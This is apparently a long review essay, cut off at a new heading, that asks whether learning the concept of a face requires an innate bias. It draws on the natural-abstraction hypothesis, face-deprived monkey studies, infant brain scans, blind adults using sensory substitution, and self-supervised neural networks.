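"This is Anna" may satisfy both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions better than "a face is present". *The Concepts* uses a wooden chair to explain why people see solid things as objects. At any moment, the position of one part shows where the others are, and the chair keeps its shape over time. Anna's bone structure is like the chair's shape. Someone who knows her can recognise it on both Monday and Friday. Once it is known, the lighting and her expression on Monday reveal little about the lighting and her expression on Friday. But the learner has to see Anna often and clearly enough to learn her face, and someone has to supply her name because it isn't visible there.

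"This face is attractive" is different because it depends partly on the viewer. Suppose attractiveness depends on proportions that a viewer can judge from either half of the face. It then meets the redundancy condition, and any learner whose latent explains both halves has the information needed to judge it. But "this nose is longer than 50 millimetres" also meets this condition, as do endless other ways of dividing up faces. The viewer's needs or tastes determine where to draw the line, even though the proportions themselves are real features of the face.

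If many people share a taste, though, it affects the world. *The Concepts* makes this argument about laws. People invented laws, but aliens would need the concept to predict what police and courts will do, and they couldn't change the laws just by thinking about them differently. Similarly, a learner that watched how people treat each other could work out which faces they find attractive without sharing their taste.

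Whether a woman is "my mother" depends on which infant is looking at her, so her face alone can't settle it. Her own infant, however, repeatedly encounters her face, voice and smell together, and each identifies the same person. The infant could learn to pick out "the person who is usually here" from that pattern without any help. That person matters more than the equally familiar ceiling because the infant needs her care.

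Hands are harder to find than faces. A hand is flexible, unlike a chair or a skull, so knowing where the thumb is doesn't help much in locating the little finger. In Harari's videos, hands rarely stood out visually but could be detected because they moved other things. A learner that sees only still photographs may therefore miss much of the structure that makes "hand" a natural concept in the world.

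Letters are natural only because people make them. *The Concepts* points out that manufacturers can change which types of vehicle exist by building new ones, and printers have done the same with letters. A child now sees thousands of copies of the letter A, and evolution can't have provided a bias specifically for it. So a concept can be natural in a child's data without an innate bias for that concept. But children usually have teachers, so this doesn't show that they would form concepts of letters without help.

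Faces can be a natural category in the world and still be absent from a learner's data. If every adult in a nursery wore a blank mask over the whole face, the infant would see no faces, and an innate bias towards them would have nothing to select. The infant could still learn "head" from the outline and "person" from voices and movement. If the masks covered only the mouth, the eyes and forehead would still be enough to reveal a face, though the infant might form a concept of faces that didn't include mouths. Researchers have raised monkeys under similar conditions.

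### From natural abstraction to dispensable biases

The hypothesis suggests an argument that an infant doesn't need an innate face bias to end up with the human concept of a face:

1. The world contains a compact summary that corresponds to "face".
2. The learner's data reveal it, even if the learner has no bias towards looking at faces.
3. A capable learner with limited memory comes to represent the natural summaries in its data.
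4. The summary it reaches is the one that people call a face.

If all four premises are true, the innate bias toward faces affects only how soon the learner forms the concept. The learner would still need some inductive bias, because Mitchell's counting argument applies to any learner without one. A preference for small summaries is itself an inductive bias.

*The Concepts* supports the third premise with a counting argument. A one-megabyte image contains about 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort all such images into those with a dog and those without. People usually learn what "dog" means from one to five examples. They must therefore have narrowed the possibilities to a short list before they heard the word, by noticing patterns that other people also notice.

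This is good evidence that people share a short list, but not that the list comes from the world, because two infants with the same innate bias would also tend to notice the same things. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners themselves are similar. All humans have similar brains, so settling the matter requires evidence from learners that differ from humans in the relevant way.

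A learner could group the same things at different levels of detail, as animals, heads, faces, human faces or views of Anna, and each of these could be natural for some choice of parts. *The Concepts* gives the example of two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. They have the same pressure but may have different temperatures, so pressure is the natural latent between the pistons, while the natural latent within each piston also includes temperature. In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says that each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions and that less capable learners use only some of them. That would rule out an endless variety of concepts, but a learner could still end up with "head" and not "face", which is a problem for the fourth premise. An innate bias might determine whether the learner forms "face".

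Whether F is a natural latent depends on how the data are divided into variables. Suppose a picture consists of four bits. The left half is (F, a) and the right half is (F, b), where F is 1 if there is a face and a and b are random background. F is then a natural latent between the halves. If the same bits are divided so that both copies of F are in one part and a and b are in the other, the two parts share no information and F is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the learners use the same division. Dividing pictures by location is reasonable because neighbouring points usually belong to the same object, and both the retina and a convolutional network keep them together. The first premise may therefore depend on a built-in bias about space, but not on one about faces.

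*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines factor analysis, a simple model that explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. Even a learner that knows how many causes there are may not be able to determine their values uniquely. Two learners could then agree on the data and still assign different hidden values to the same picture. This is less of a problem for "a face is present", because the redundancy condition requires the picture to leave almost no doubt about whether one is. It could matter more for moods and other qualities that a face only weakly indicates.

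*Abstractions are not Natural* describes two learners that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first will form the concept "blue". Wentworth replies that learners don't need similar sensors to reach the same concepts, but that they have to be more capable the more their sensors differ. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but eventually discovered both. Another commenter mentions Tadoma, in which deafblind people follow speech by touching the speaker's face. These replies are persuasive about what a capable learner can eventually work out, but they give little reason to expect a newborn with blurred vision to form the same concept of a face as a network trained on sharp photographs.

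**Different needs.** The same post describes a game on a board of 36 black or white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the rim white and the centre black. If both have to use short programs, the author expects the first to have a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "rim". This is a thought experiment. Wentworth disagrees that learners need similar goals to form the same concepts. He says that one of the main things that would prove the hypothesis wrong is learners with different goals failing to converge, provided that the goals reward general abilities and the learners acquire them.

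A commenter points out that if both players used the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. A learner living among people is in this position. Even if it had no interest in faces, it would have to predict people, who look at faces, draw them and put them on dolls. It might well learn the concept of a face without an innate bias toward faces, partly because the people around it have that bias.

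## What brains develop with and without early sight of faces

At least two laboratories have raised monkeys that saw almost no faces. The results are easier to interpret if you know how face-selective cortex develops in monkeys and children who see faces every day.

### Monkeys that see faces from birth

Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017), in *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, scanned four infant macaques repeatedly, two of them from the age of ten days to more than two years. The monkeys lived with their mothers for the first four to six months, so they saw plenty of faces. In adult macaques, the main face-selective regions are small patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. In these four, the adult pattern of patches was clear by 153, 199, 207 and 277 days. It then hardly changed, even in small details that differed between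 monkeys.

The regions that became face patches were active long before that. At about three months, they responded equally strongly to faces and objects. Over the following months, their response to objects shrank while their response to faces stayed strong. Face patches therefore seem to form mainly by losing their response to other things.

Monkeys under two months old wouldn't look at still pictures, so researchers showed them films of monkeys grooming each other, the same films with the faces pixelated, and scenes such as traffic. In three monkeys aged 30 to 48 days, the regions that later become face patches responded more to the grooming films than to the scenes. But these regions responded about as much when the faces were pixelated, so they can't have been responding specifically to faces.

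Scans may miss some early selectivity, because a few face-selective neurons scattered among many others might not show up. Livingstone and colleagues cite earlier electrode recordings that found individual face-selective neurons in this part of the cortex in monkeys as young as 39 days.

The researchers also looked for an earlier preference for faces in deeper brain structures that might train the cortex. The pulvinar and the amygdala both respond to faces in adults, but neither showed a preference for faces at any age in these monkeys, which is evidence against either one training the cortex. The analysis didn't cover the superior colliculus, where Morton and Johnson placed Conspec.

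### Human infants at two months

Human infants may have face-selective cortex sooner. Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite a scanning study that found it in several regions in infants aged two to nine months. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, are more sceptical of the infant scans because studies of three- to six-month-olds compared films of faces with films of scenes. These films also differ in other ways, including how much movement they show and where in the view it occurs.

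*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, a Dublin study, mostly avoided this dispute by leaving out human faces. The researchers scanned awake infants and got usable data from 101 of 130 at about two months and 44 of 65 at about nine months. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, fences, food, supermarket shelves, shopping carts, towels and trees. The researchers then checked whether two pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns of brain activity than two from different categories.

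At two months, patterns of activity in infants' high-level visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, already differed between categories. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things, even after the researchers allowed for differences in size, colour, elongation and compactness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect animate/inanimate division, the patterns scored 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The rubber duck grouped with the animals at every age, which suggests that the division depends on how things look rather than on whether they are alive. Cats, squirrels and rubber ducks also have faces, so the study may not have removed faces from the comparison as completely as the list of categories implies.

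The signal in the youngest infants was very faint. In their high-level cortex, the average correlations between different infants' response patterns all lay between −0.008 and 0.008. The categories appear only after averaging over a large group, so we can't learn much about any single infant from the study.

Development also didn't progress from simple features to complex ones. A region on the side of the brain that, in adults, responds to objects showed almost no consistent pattern of activity at two months and only a weak one at nine months. Yet activity in cortex that comes later in the usual processing order already differed by picture category.

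The researchers compared the infants' brain activity with that of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, before and after training. The trained network matched the infants' activity better than the untrained one at every age. A version trained without labels did about as well, and some of its layers matched high-level cortex better in infants than in adults. This shows that training on images can produce features like the infants', but evolution could have produced similar features in another way. The researchers doubt that two months of blurry vision is the whole explanation. They suggest that the cortex may start with a rough ability to tell categories apart, which experience then refines.

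These results conflict with the monkey scans less than they seem to. A region can have different patterns of activity for cats and trees without any patch of it responding more to cats overall. So the month-old monkeys' cortex might have distinguished faces from other things before it had any face patches.

### A year among masks

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, wore welders' masks while raising three rhesus macaques by hand for about a year. The macaques could see their caretakers' bodies and gloved hands. They could also hear and smell the other monkeys in the room, but a curtain hid those monkeys from view. They had toys, furry surrogates that moved when they did, and several play sessions a day. They saw faces only in some of the images used in tests, which took up at most two hours a week, and saw none before they were 90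 days old.

Four ordinarily raised monkeys had the usual face patches, while the deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face-selective responses or none. To test whether the weak responses were reliable, the researchers excluded the parts of cortex that preferred objects and measured how well the remaining map of face responses matched from one scan to the next. The correlation was 0.72 in the ordinary monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, which is close to what pure noise would produce.

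The damage was specific to face regions. The deprived monkeys had regions for bodies and scenes in the normal places. They also had strong hand regions, which averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the other monkeys. These lay mostly where hand regions normally do, so they hadn't simply replaced the face regions. The areas where face regions normally develop still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

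The researchers also tracked the monkeys' eyes as they looked freely at pictures. In the 19 pictures with clearly visible faces and hands, every ordinary monkey looked more at the faces and every deprived monkey looked more at the hands. With pictures that contained neither, the groups behaved alike. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that monkeys aren't born with a tendency to look at faces, and that ordinary infants learn it because faces are rewarding.

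This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The researchers tested ordinary infant monkeys from two days old but face-deprived ones only from 90 days. Human newborns' preference for faces weakens within three months even when they see faces constantly, so a monkey with an innate bias and no faces to learn from might well show no preference at 90 days. Arcaro and colleagues reply that a predisposition that needs experience to survive is weak and difficult to distinguish from learning. But Morton and Johnson propose just such a weak, short-lived bias in their two-process theory, and it could still give the cortex its first few weeks of training data.

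In a later exchange, Livingstone (2018) supported the two-process theory but still rejected an actual face template. That leaves a narrower disagreement about how specific the early bias is.

### Sugita's monkeys

Nine years earlier, Sugita had reported almost the opposite in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008). His monkeys saw no faces for 6 to 24 months. When he then tested them with photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individual faces of both species apart. He concluded that some ability to process faces doesn't depend on experience.

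| | Arcaro and colleagues | Sugita |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species | Rhesus macaques | Japanese macaques |
| Time without faces | About a year, with brief exposure in tests from 90 days | 6 to 24 months, with none before the first test |
| Looking test | Free viewing of pictures that contained both faces and hands | Two pictures side by side, with faces compared with objects |
| Reported preference | Hands over faces | Faces over objects |

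Arcaro and colleagues re-examined the figures in Sugita's paper and point out that, although his deprived monkeys looked at faces more than objects on average, the difference was statistically significant only in the monkeys that had seen faces. The same was true of telling faces apart. This weakens Sugita's claim considerably. But a non-significant result in a small group isn't evidence that the preference was absent, and a difference that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

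Both results could also be right. A monkey fed and handled for a year by people whose hands it could see may like hands best, faces next and objects least. Sugita's test of faces against objects would then find a preference for faces, and the test of faces against hands would not. Experimenters could settle this by showing deprived monkeys faces, hands and objects in pairs before the monkeys had seen any other faces.

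Species may matter too. Sgadò and colleagues review evidence that rhesus and Japanese macaques differ in how they respond to the faces of other species. They also cite work on three-week-old rhesus infants raised without faces, which they interpret as support for a coarse early representation of faces. If that is correct, Arcaro's monkeys may have had a bias that faded before the first test. But if Sugita is also right, such a bias doesn't always fade, since his monkeys would have kept their preference for at least six months without seeing a face.

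Parr, Murphy and colleagues, in *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys*, found that infants preferred the faces of their own species from birth and that this preference later reversed. A test at one age is therefore a poor guide to face preferences.

### Seeing faces late

After the deprivation, Sugita let the monkeys see either human or monkey faces for a month. They soon became good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, but had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. Early experience of one kind of face seems to have narrowed which faces they could later learn to tell apart.

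Livingstone's laboratory moved its three face-deprived monkeys into ordinary social groups, where they settled in normally. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested them two, three or five years later. The two with less experience of faces still preferred to look at hands, while the one with five years of experience had lost that preference. Neurons in the relevant cortex of all three responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The researchers also used pictures of 18 monkeys with threatening and neutral expressions. They could identify the individual and its expression from the responses of neurons in ordinary monkeys, but could do neither reliably from those in the deprived monkeys.

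In another abstract, Sharma and colleagues report more recovery, saying that face-deprived monkeys do acquire selectivity for faces and a habit of looking at them, but that the mixed responses and poor tuning for identity, expression and viewpoint remain. Both descriptions could be true if the monkeys' neurons came to favour faces over objects without distinguishing faces from hands.

So when these monkeys first saw faces affected what they eventually developed, not only how soon. Arcaro and Livingstone suggest that the cortex may have a sensitive period for faces, or that the deprived monkeys' overall visual experience may have remained different. A year of looking at hands could also have shaped the cortex in ways that later experience couldn't undo. Any of these would make an early bias towards faces more valuable.

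People who gain sight late can recover in a similar way. *Emergence of categorical face perception after extended early-onset blindness* followed five people blinded early in life by dense cataracts, who had surgery late in childhood. At first they couldn't tell faces from other patterns, but they improved markedly over the following months. Any innate template they had for faces wasn't enough for them to recognise a face on sight. Still, everything must have looked strange to them at first, and sorting natural images that ranged from unlike a face to very like one is harder than turning towards three blobs.

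### Faces by touch and by sound

People blind from birth have seen even less of faces than the monkeys. If face-selective cortex forms only through seeing faces, they shouldn't have any. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, describe an experiment in which adults blind from birth explored model faces with their hands. A region near the usual location of the fusiform face area responded more to the faces than to other objects. An earlier study of touch had found no such response, so this evidence is mixed.

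Arbel and colleagues tried sound instead. They worked with seven congenitally blind adults who already had more than 50 hours' practice with devices that turn pictures into sound. The one in this experiment, EyeMusic, works as follows:

1. It reduces the picture to a grid 50 pixels wide and 30 high.
2. It plays the grid one column at a time, from left to right.
3. Higher pixels get higher notes.
4. Each colour has its own musical instrument, brighter pixels are louder, and black is silent.

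The device took two and a half seconds to present each face. In about 12 hours of training, the participants learned to recognise six cartoon faces adapted from the children's game *Guess Who?*. In the scanner, the fusiform region responded more to these faces than to scrambled versions, and so did a region near the occipital face area. The fusiform region also responded more to the faces than to words the participants had learned to read through the same device with about the same amount of training. Hand gestures activated it too, apparently less strongly. Voices didn't activate it, although blind people rely on voices to recognise each other.

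Arbel and colleagues conclude that early visual experience isn't the key factor in producing this region's preference for faces. The comparison with words supports that conclusion, since training alone can't explain the preference. But there were few participants, and they had felt their own faces and those of people close to them for decades. The researchers had also taught them what the parts of a face were and how they fitted together. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where the brain puts information on face shape than about whether it has any such information before learning.

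The fusiform region may have connections that suit it to processing this kind of shape, whichever sense supplies it. According to the Dublin study, other scans have shown that regions that later specialize in particular categories already have their long-range connections in early infancy. Such connections could determine where a face region will form without containing any information about eyes or mouths.

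The deprived monkeys could also feel their own faces, yet scans taken while they looked at pictures of faces didn't show normal face patches. The tests were different, since nobody scanned the monkeys while they touched a face. The monkeys' visual cortex had also spent a year processing hands, toys and bodies, while the blind adults' had no images to process. Arcaro and colleagues consider it possible that categories compete for cortex. If they do, touch might shape a face region only in cortex that vision hasn't already given to other categories.

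### Maps of central and peripheral vision

Face regions form in much the same place in every member of a species, which is one of the main reasons to think they are innate. Arcaro and Livingstone offer another explanation, which starts from the maps that make up the monkey's visual system at birth. In these maps, neighbouring points in the view activate neighbouring points on the cortex. One part of each map handles the centre of vision and another handles the edges. Human newborns have such maps too. In *Movies reveal the fine-grained organization of infant visual cortex*, Ellis, Yates and colleagues (2025) partly recovered maps of this kind from the brain activity of 15 infants and toddlers watching films.

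If an infant often looks straight at faces, they repeatedly activate the part of the brain's visual map that represents the centre of view. Connections that are active together grow stronger and compete with their neighbours, and face-selective patches form there. Rooms and landscapes extend to the edges of view, so a region for scenes forms in the part of the map that represents the periphery. Every infant has the same map and similar looking habits, so these regions form in the same places from one infant to the next.

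The map may also start with a slight preference for the shapes common in faces. Many visual neurons respond best to a short line and less as the line gets longer. Near the centre of vision, each neuron covers a small area, so even a fairly short straight line can be long enough to weaken its response, while a tight curve leaves the area quickly and gets a stronger one. Central parts of the map therefore respond more to small, curved shapes, and peripheral parts to large, straight ones. Faces have many curves, while buildings have mostly straight edges. This could explain why the month-old monkeys' future face patches already responded more to films of monkeys than to scenes, whether or not the films showed faces.

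The deprived monkeys fit this account well. Their maps were normal, and their average map correlated at 0.82 with that of the ordinary monkeys. In the ordinary monkeys, the face patches lay towards the central part of the map. The deprived monkeys had not seen faces, and they formed no face patches despite their normal maps.

Further evidence comes from brain regions for things that neither monkeys nor people could have evolved a bias towards. Arcaro and Livingstone describe monkeys that learned to tell written symbols apart when young and developed regions for them in consistent places. People who can read have a region for text, and adults who played a lot of *Pokémon* as children have cortex that responds selectively to its characters.

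The blind adults are harder to explain. They have never looked straight at anything, so looking habits can't have put their face region where it is. Arcaro and Livingstone note that the layout of the visual maps survives in people blind from birth, and the maps' preference for small, curved shapes might survive too. But that wouldn't explain how touch or sound reaches the right part of the map, so the theory probably also needs something like the inborn long-range connections.

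In this account, a bias in attention helps determine where the face region forms and how quickly. Arcaro and colleagues say their model requires infants to look selectively at certain categories from early on. They think a general attraction to movement and small dark features, together with rewards from caretakers, would be enough to produce this selective looking. A crude innate face detector would explain it equally well, and the scans don't show which explanation is right.

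### Removing faces and removing the bias

Arcaro's experiment is often treated as a test of whether infants need an innate bias towards faces. It changed something else. An experimenter can take away the bias, the faces or both:

| | The learner sees faces | The learner sees no faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innate face bias | Ordinary infant | Face-deprived infant |
| No innate face bias | Infant without the bias | Infant with neither |

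If monkeys are born with a face bias, the deprived monkeys had it at birth too. Yu and colleagues suggest that the fast preference for faces in the adult colliculus, if newborns also have it, could explain why newborns look at faces before they have face patches. Masks wouldn't remove such a circuit, but they would leave it with almost nothing to respond to.

The deprivation does rule out a face region in the cortex that forms and survives without any sight of faces. The deprived monkeys could still have been born with a face region and lost it, because nobody scanned them as newborns. But Livingstone and colleagues scanned ordinary monkeys from the first weeks of life and found no sign of an innate region.

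The experiment can't test whether "face" is a natural abstraction either, because these monkeys' data hardly contained the category.

The monkeys' hand regions are more informative because they show that a category can get its own region, and strongly attract attention, if it appears often and matters to the animal. The deprived monkeys developed large hand regions and looked at hands whenever they could, though nobody has proposed that macaques are born with a detector for gloved hands. Faces appear often and matter a great deal to any infant with a mother, so the same process might produce a face region without an innate face bias. Hands also move, carry food and pick things up, so more general biases may have drawn the monkeys' attention to them, but that wouldn't be evidence for a bias specific to faces.

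A direct test would require infants that lack the bias but grow up surrounded by faces. Experimenters could try silencing the newborn colliculus, but this would disrupt how the animal looks at everything, not only faces. Artificial networks are much easier to manipulate. Engineers can leave out any built-in preference for faces and train the network with or without pictures of them. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network without faces, and unlike Arcaro's monkeys, it still developed units selective for faces.

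## What neural networks learn about faces without an innate bias

"Learning about faces" covers at least four abilities, and the evidence for each is different. A network that developed face-selective units without training on faces would not by itself show that an innate bias is unnecessary for all four. A learner detects a face when it registers that one is present. It groups faces when it represents them as similar to each other and different from other things, without anyone telling it the category. It tells individuals apart when it represents Anna's face differently from her sister's but still recognises Anna from the side. It reads gaze or expression when it can work out where Anna is looking or how she feels.

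The networks in the experiments below have no built-in preference for faces. They differ in whether their training pictures contained faces and in whether anyone labelled those faces. A network that learns to recognise people from thousands of named photographs receives supervision that no infant gets.

### Detecting a face

*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes an early success. The researchers trained a network of several layers on unlabelled images and then looked for the single unit that best separated faces from other pictures. That unit classified 81.7% of the test pictures correctly. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, because only about 35% of the pictures showed faces. The best of 100,000 simple filters taken at random from the training images scored 74%, about eight points less than the trained unit. The network contained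 a fairly good face detector, but the researchers needed labelled faces to find it because nothing in the network identified which unit it was.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported face-selective units in networks that had no training. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. In 100 such networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. A simple classifier learned to detect faces from the responses of such units almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

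Baek and colleagues think that layers of random filters produce preferences for many different patterns, and that objects with a simple, distinctive layout are likely to match some of them. Some units preferred objects other than faces. In one comparison, 772 units preferred horns, 465 preferred faces and 7 preferred hands. If brains work the same way, a newborn could have a crude face detector that neither evolution nor experience had specifically shaped.

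Later studies cast doubt on these units. In the preprint *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) examined 20 untrained networks and found no units that met their strict criterion for category selectivity. Some units met a looser criterion, but their preferences didn't consistently carry over to new pictures. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, and Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same inconsistency in untrained networks.

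Baek and colleagues found that their units preferred faces from four new image sets, so the studies conflict. The choice of comparison pictures may partly explain why. A unit that responds to pale ovals will look face-selective if the comparison pictures include no other pale ovals, such as plates. On current evidence, random wiring could plausibly produce a weak face signal, but probably not a reliable face detector.

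Networks trained on pictures containing faces do better, even without labels. Janini and Cichy tested eight self-supervised networks, and the face-selective units in all eight responded more to faces than to anything else in two new sets of pictures. They also responded more to objects that happen to look like faces than to similar objects that don't. People make the same mistake, known as pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found humanlike pareidolia in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. Janini and Cichy's result shows that some sensitivity to illusory faces can develop without a training task that involves faces.

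However, the eight networks did badly on simplified faces. Only one responded significantly more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four responded more to the objects. Four networks responded more to pictures of eyes alone than to objects, and three responded more to the objects. So a network can learn to detect photographed faces well and still fail to detect the simple patterns that attract newborns.

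### How contrastive learning can bring faces together

Contrastive learning is a kind of self-supervised learning that trains a network to recognise two altered versions of one picture as a pair. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a photograph and makes two versions of it, for example by cropping different parts and changing the colours. For Janini and Cichy's networks, a crop could cover as little as 8% of the picture.
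2. The network turns each version into a list of numbers.
3. The program adjusts the weights so that the two lists become more alike and the lists for different photographs become less alike.
4. It repeats this for all the photographs, without using any labels.

A common formula for the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sₖ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two versions of the same photograph, and sₖ is the similarity to the kth other photograph. The sum runs over all the other photographs in the comparison. The setting τ controls how much the most similar of them count.

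This formula pushes faces apart, and no term in it rewards the network for grouping them. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and that one version of Anna's photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to another version of it, 0.6 to a photograph of Ben, and 0 to a photograph of a teapot. The loss is then 0.127, almost all of it due to the similarity between Anna's and Ben's photographs.

If training lowers the similarity between Anna and Ben to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.018. Lowering the similarity to 0, so that Ben is as unlike Anna as the teapot is, would reduce the loss by only another 0.017, to 0.001. Most of the pressure to separate the two faces is therefore gone while they are still much more similar to each other than to the teapot.

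Cropping can explain why the network gives the faces similar lists. One crop may show Anna's eyes and the other her mouth, and the network has to give both crops similar lists. It has to do the same for Ben. A network with limited capacity can't memorise every pair of crops from more than a million photographs, so it does better by learning what usually goes together, such as eyes and mouths. Anna's eyes look like Ben's, so the lists for their eyes are similar from the start. Making the list for each person's mouth more like the list for their eyes therefore makes the lists for the two mouths similar as well.

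This is close to the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because the presence of a face helps the network match two crops. But Anna's skin colour, the lighting and the blue wall behind her also help. The method rewards the network for using anything the crops share.

Prince and colleagues used a variant called Barlow Twins, which makes the two lists match while keeping the numbers within a list from duplicating each other. It doesn't directly compare photographs with each other, but Prince and colleagues argue that it also leads the network to represent every photograph distinctly.

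### Faces as a category

Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet with this method on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. They then identified selective units as neuroscientists identify selective regions, by comparing responses to faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The trained units were also about twice as selective, and they remained selective for the same categories when tested on 400 new pictures. Another contrastive method, described in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, also produced face-selective units. The paper presents such networks as proofs of what a learner could extract from its input, not as direct models of the brain.

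Prince and colleagues switched off one group of units at a time and measured how well the network still recognised each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Removing the face units impaired recognition of quite different categories from removing the scene units (the two patterns of impairment had a correlation of −0.21), so the groups have different functions. But ImageNet has no "face" category, so this test couldn't show directly that the face units are needed for recognising faces.

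The two studies from 2026 disagree about how closely such units resemble the human fusiform face area. Janini and Cichy scanned 32 people while they looked at 40 kinds of picture, and averaged the responses to each kind. The averages for the networks' face units had a mean correlation of 0.73 with those for the face area. When they left out the pictures of faces, the correlation was still 0.59, so the units resembled the brain region in more than their preference for faces. For instance, both responded more to round things than to boxy ones.

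Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 individual photographs instead. After they corrected for noise, the typical correlation between one person's face area and another's was 0.98. They tested 36 trained networks, and even the best one's face units fell 0.32 short of the agreement between people. Averaging over many pictures of one kind hides differences between individual pictures, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Both studies support the claim that training without face labels produces a face category, but the second makes it less likely that the category is the same as ours.

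ImageNet poorly represents what an infant sees. Orhan and Lake's work with children's head-camera video is more realistic, although it is mostly about categories in general rather than faces. In the 2020 study, Orhan and colleagues cut each child's video into 288-second episodes and trained a network to classify frames by episode. Two hundred hours of video make about 2,500 episodes. Within an episode, the light and the viewing angle keep changing while the room and the people mostly stay the same, so the network has to rely on the features that persist across frames.

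Orhan and colleagues then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using about 58,000 frames in 26 classes from one child's video. Networks trained on episodes did better than contrastive networks trained on the same video, and sometimes better than a network trained on ImageNet. Those trained on the other two children's video also did well on these frames, so what they had learned wasn't specific to one family's house. The networks could distinguish hands from feet and chairs from tables, even though the objects in each pair often appear in the same picture.

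In the later study, Orhan and Lake also trained networks on video from the other two children, and these did only slightly worse than those trained on the first child's video. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 photographs, did about as well as those trained on the first child's video. Without labels, the networks placed different kinds of dog near each other, and did the same with birds, vehicles and food. A network that forms these groups would probably form one for faces too, since faces are at least as common in a child's life as birds. But both studies mainly tested objects, places and body parts such as hands, so the evidence for faces is indirect.

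The networks were also more sensitive to backgrounds than a network trained on all of ImageNet. Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the objects from the backgrounds. If so, an infant's habit of looking straight at faces might help with this weakness.

These networks trained on the same video many times, which no infant can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a newer method, by Yang and Ren, that goes through the video once and keeps only a small store of earlier frames. It performs competitively with the usual repeated training, so repetition on that scale doesn't seem to be essential.

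### Telling people apart

Most of the evidence about recognising individuals comes from networks trained with identity labels. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both tasks separated into a system for faces and a system for objects. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, its early stages were general and only the final ones were dedicated to faces. Other categories separated too, to varying degrees.

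"We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers. That is true of the network's design, but the researchers trained it to tell people apart, which is a face-specific task. The experiment is good evidence that a learner with a strong reason to recognise people doesn't need an innate face module, but it doesn't show where an infant would get that reason.

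Networks trained on face recognition also reproduce some well-known quirks of human perception. For example, people are much worse at recognising faces upside down, and practice with upright faces is enough to explain this effect in adults, without an innate template. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found many such effects in networks trained to recognise faces. They also found that a network trained to recognise cars did worse when the cars were upside down, and that networks trained on inverted faces did worse on upright ones.

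Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features, and identity face classification*, trained networks on 64 sets of faces. The sets contained between 2 and 1,000 people, with between 1 and 300 photographs of each. The networks then had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy never exceeded 75% when the training set had fewer than ten people or fewer than five photographs per person, however large the other number was.

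A network that saw mostly three people, as infants do in their first year, would be bad at telling strangers apart. An infant wouldn't necessarily be, because infants also learn from everything else they see and at first need to recognise only a few people. But the network's difficulty is a reason to doubt that an attentional bias towards faces could quickly produce adult face recognition, since the bias only gives the infant more views of the same few people.

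Identity labels teach a network to group different photographs of the same person, which contrastive learning on still photographs doesn't do. Rosemblaum and colleagues compared photographs pixel by pixel and found that two pictures of the same person from different angles differed more than pictures of two people from the same angle. In a network trained on all the labelled faces, the two pictures of the same person differed less. A contrastive network treats a photograph of Anna on Monday and one of her on Friday as unrelated images, so it pushes them apart.

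Video can connect the views of Anna's face as she turns her head, but it doesn't connect views from different days unless something else stays the same. For an infant, that could be Anna's voice.

### A network that had never seen a face

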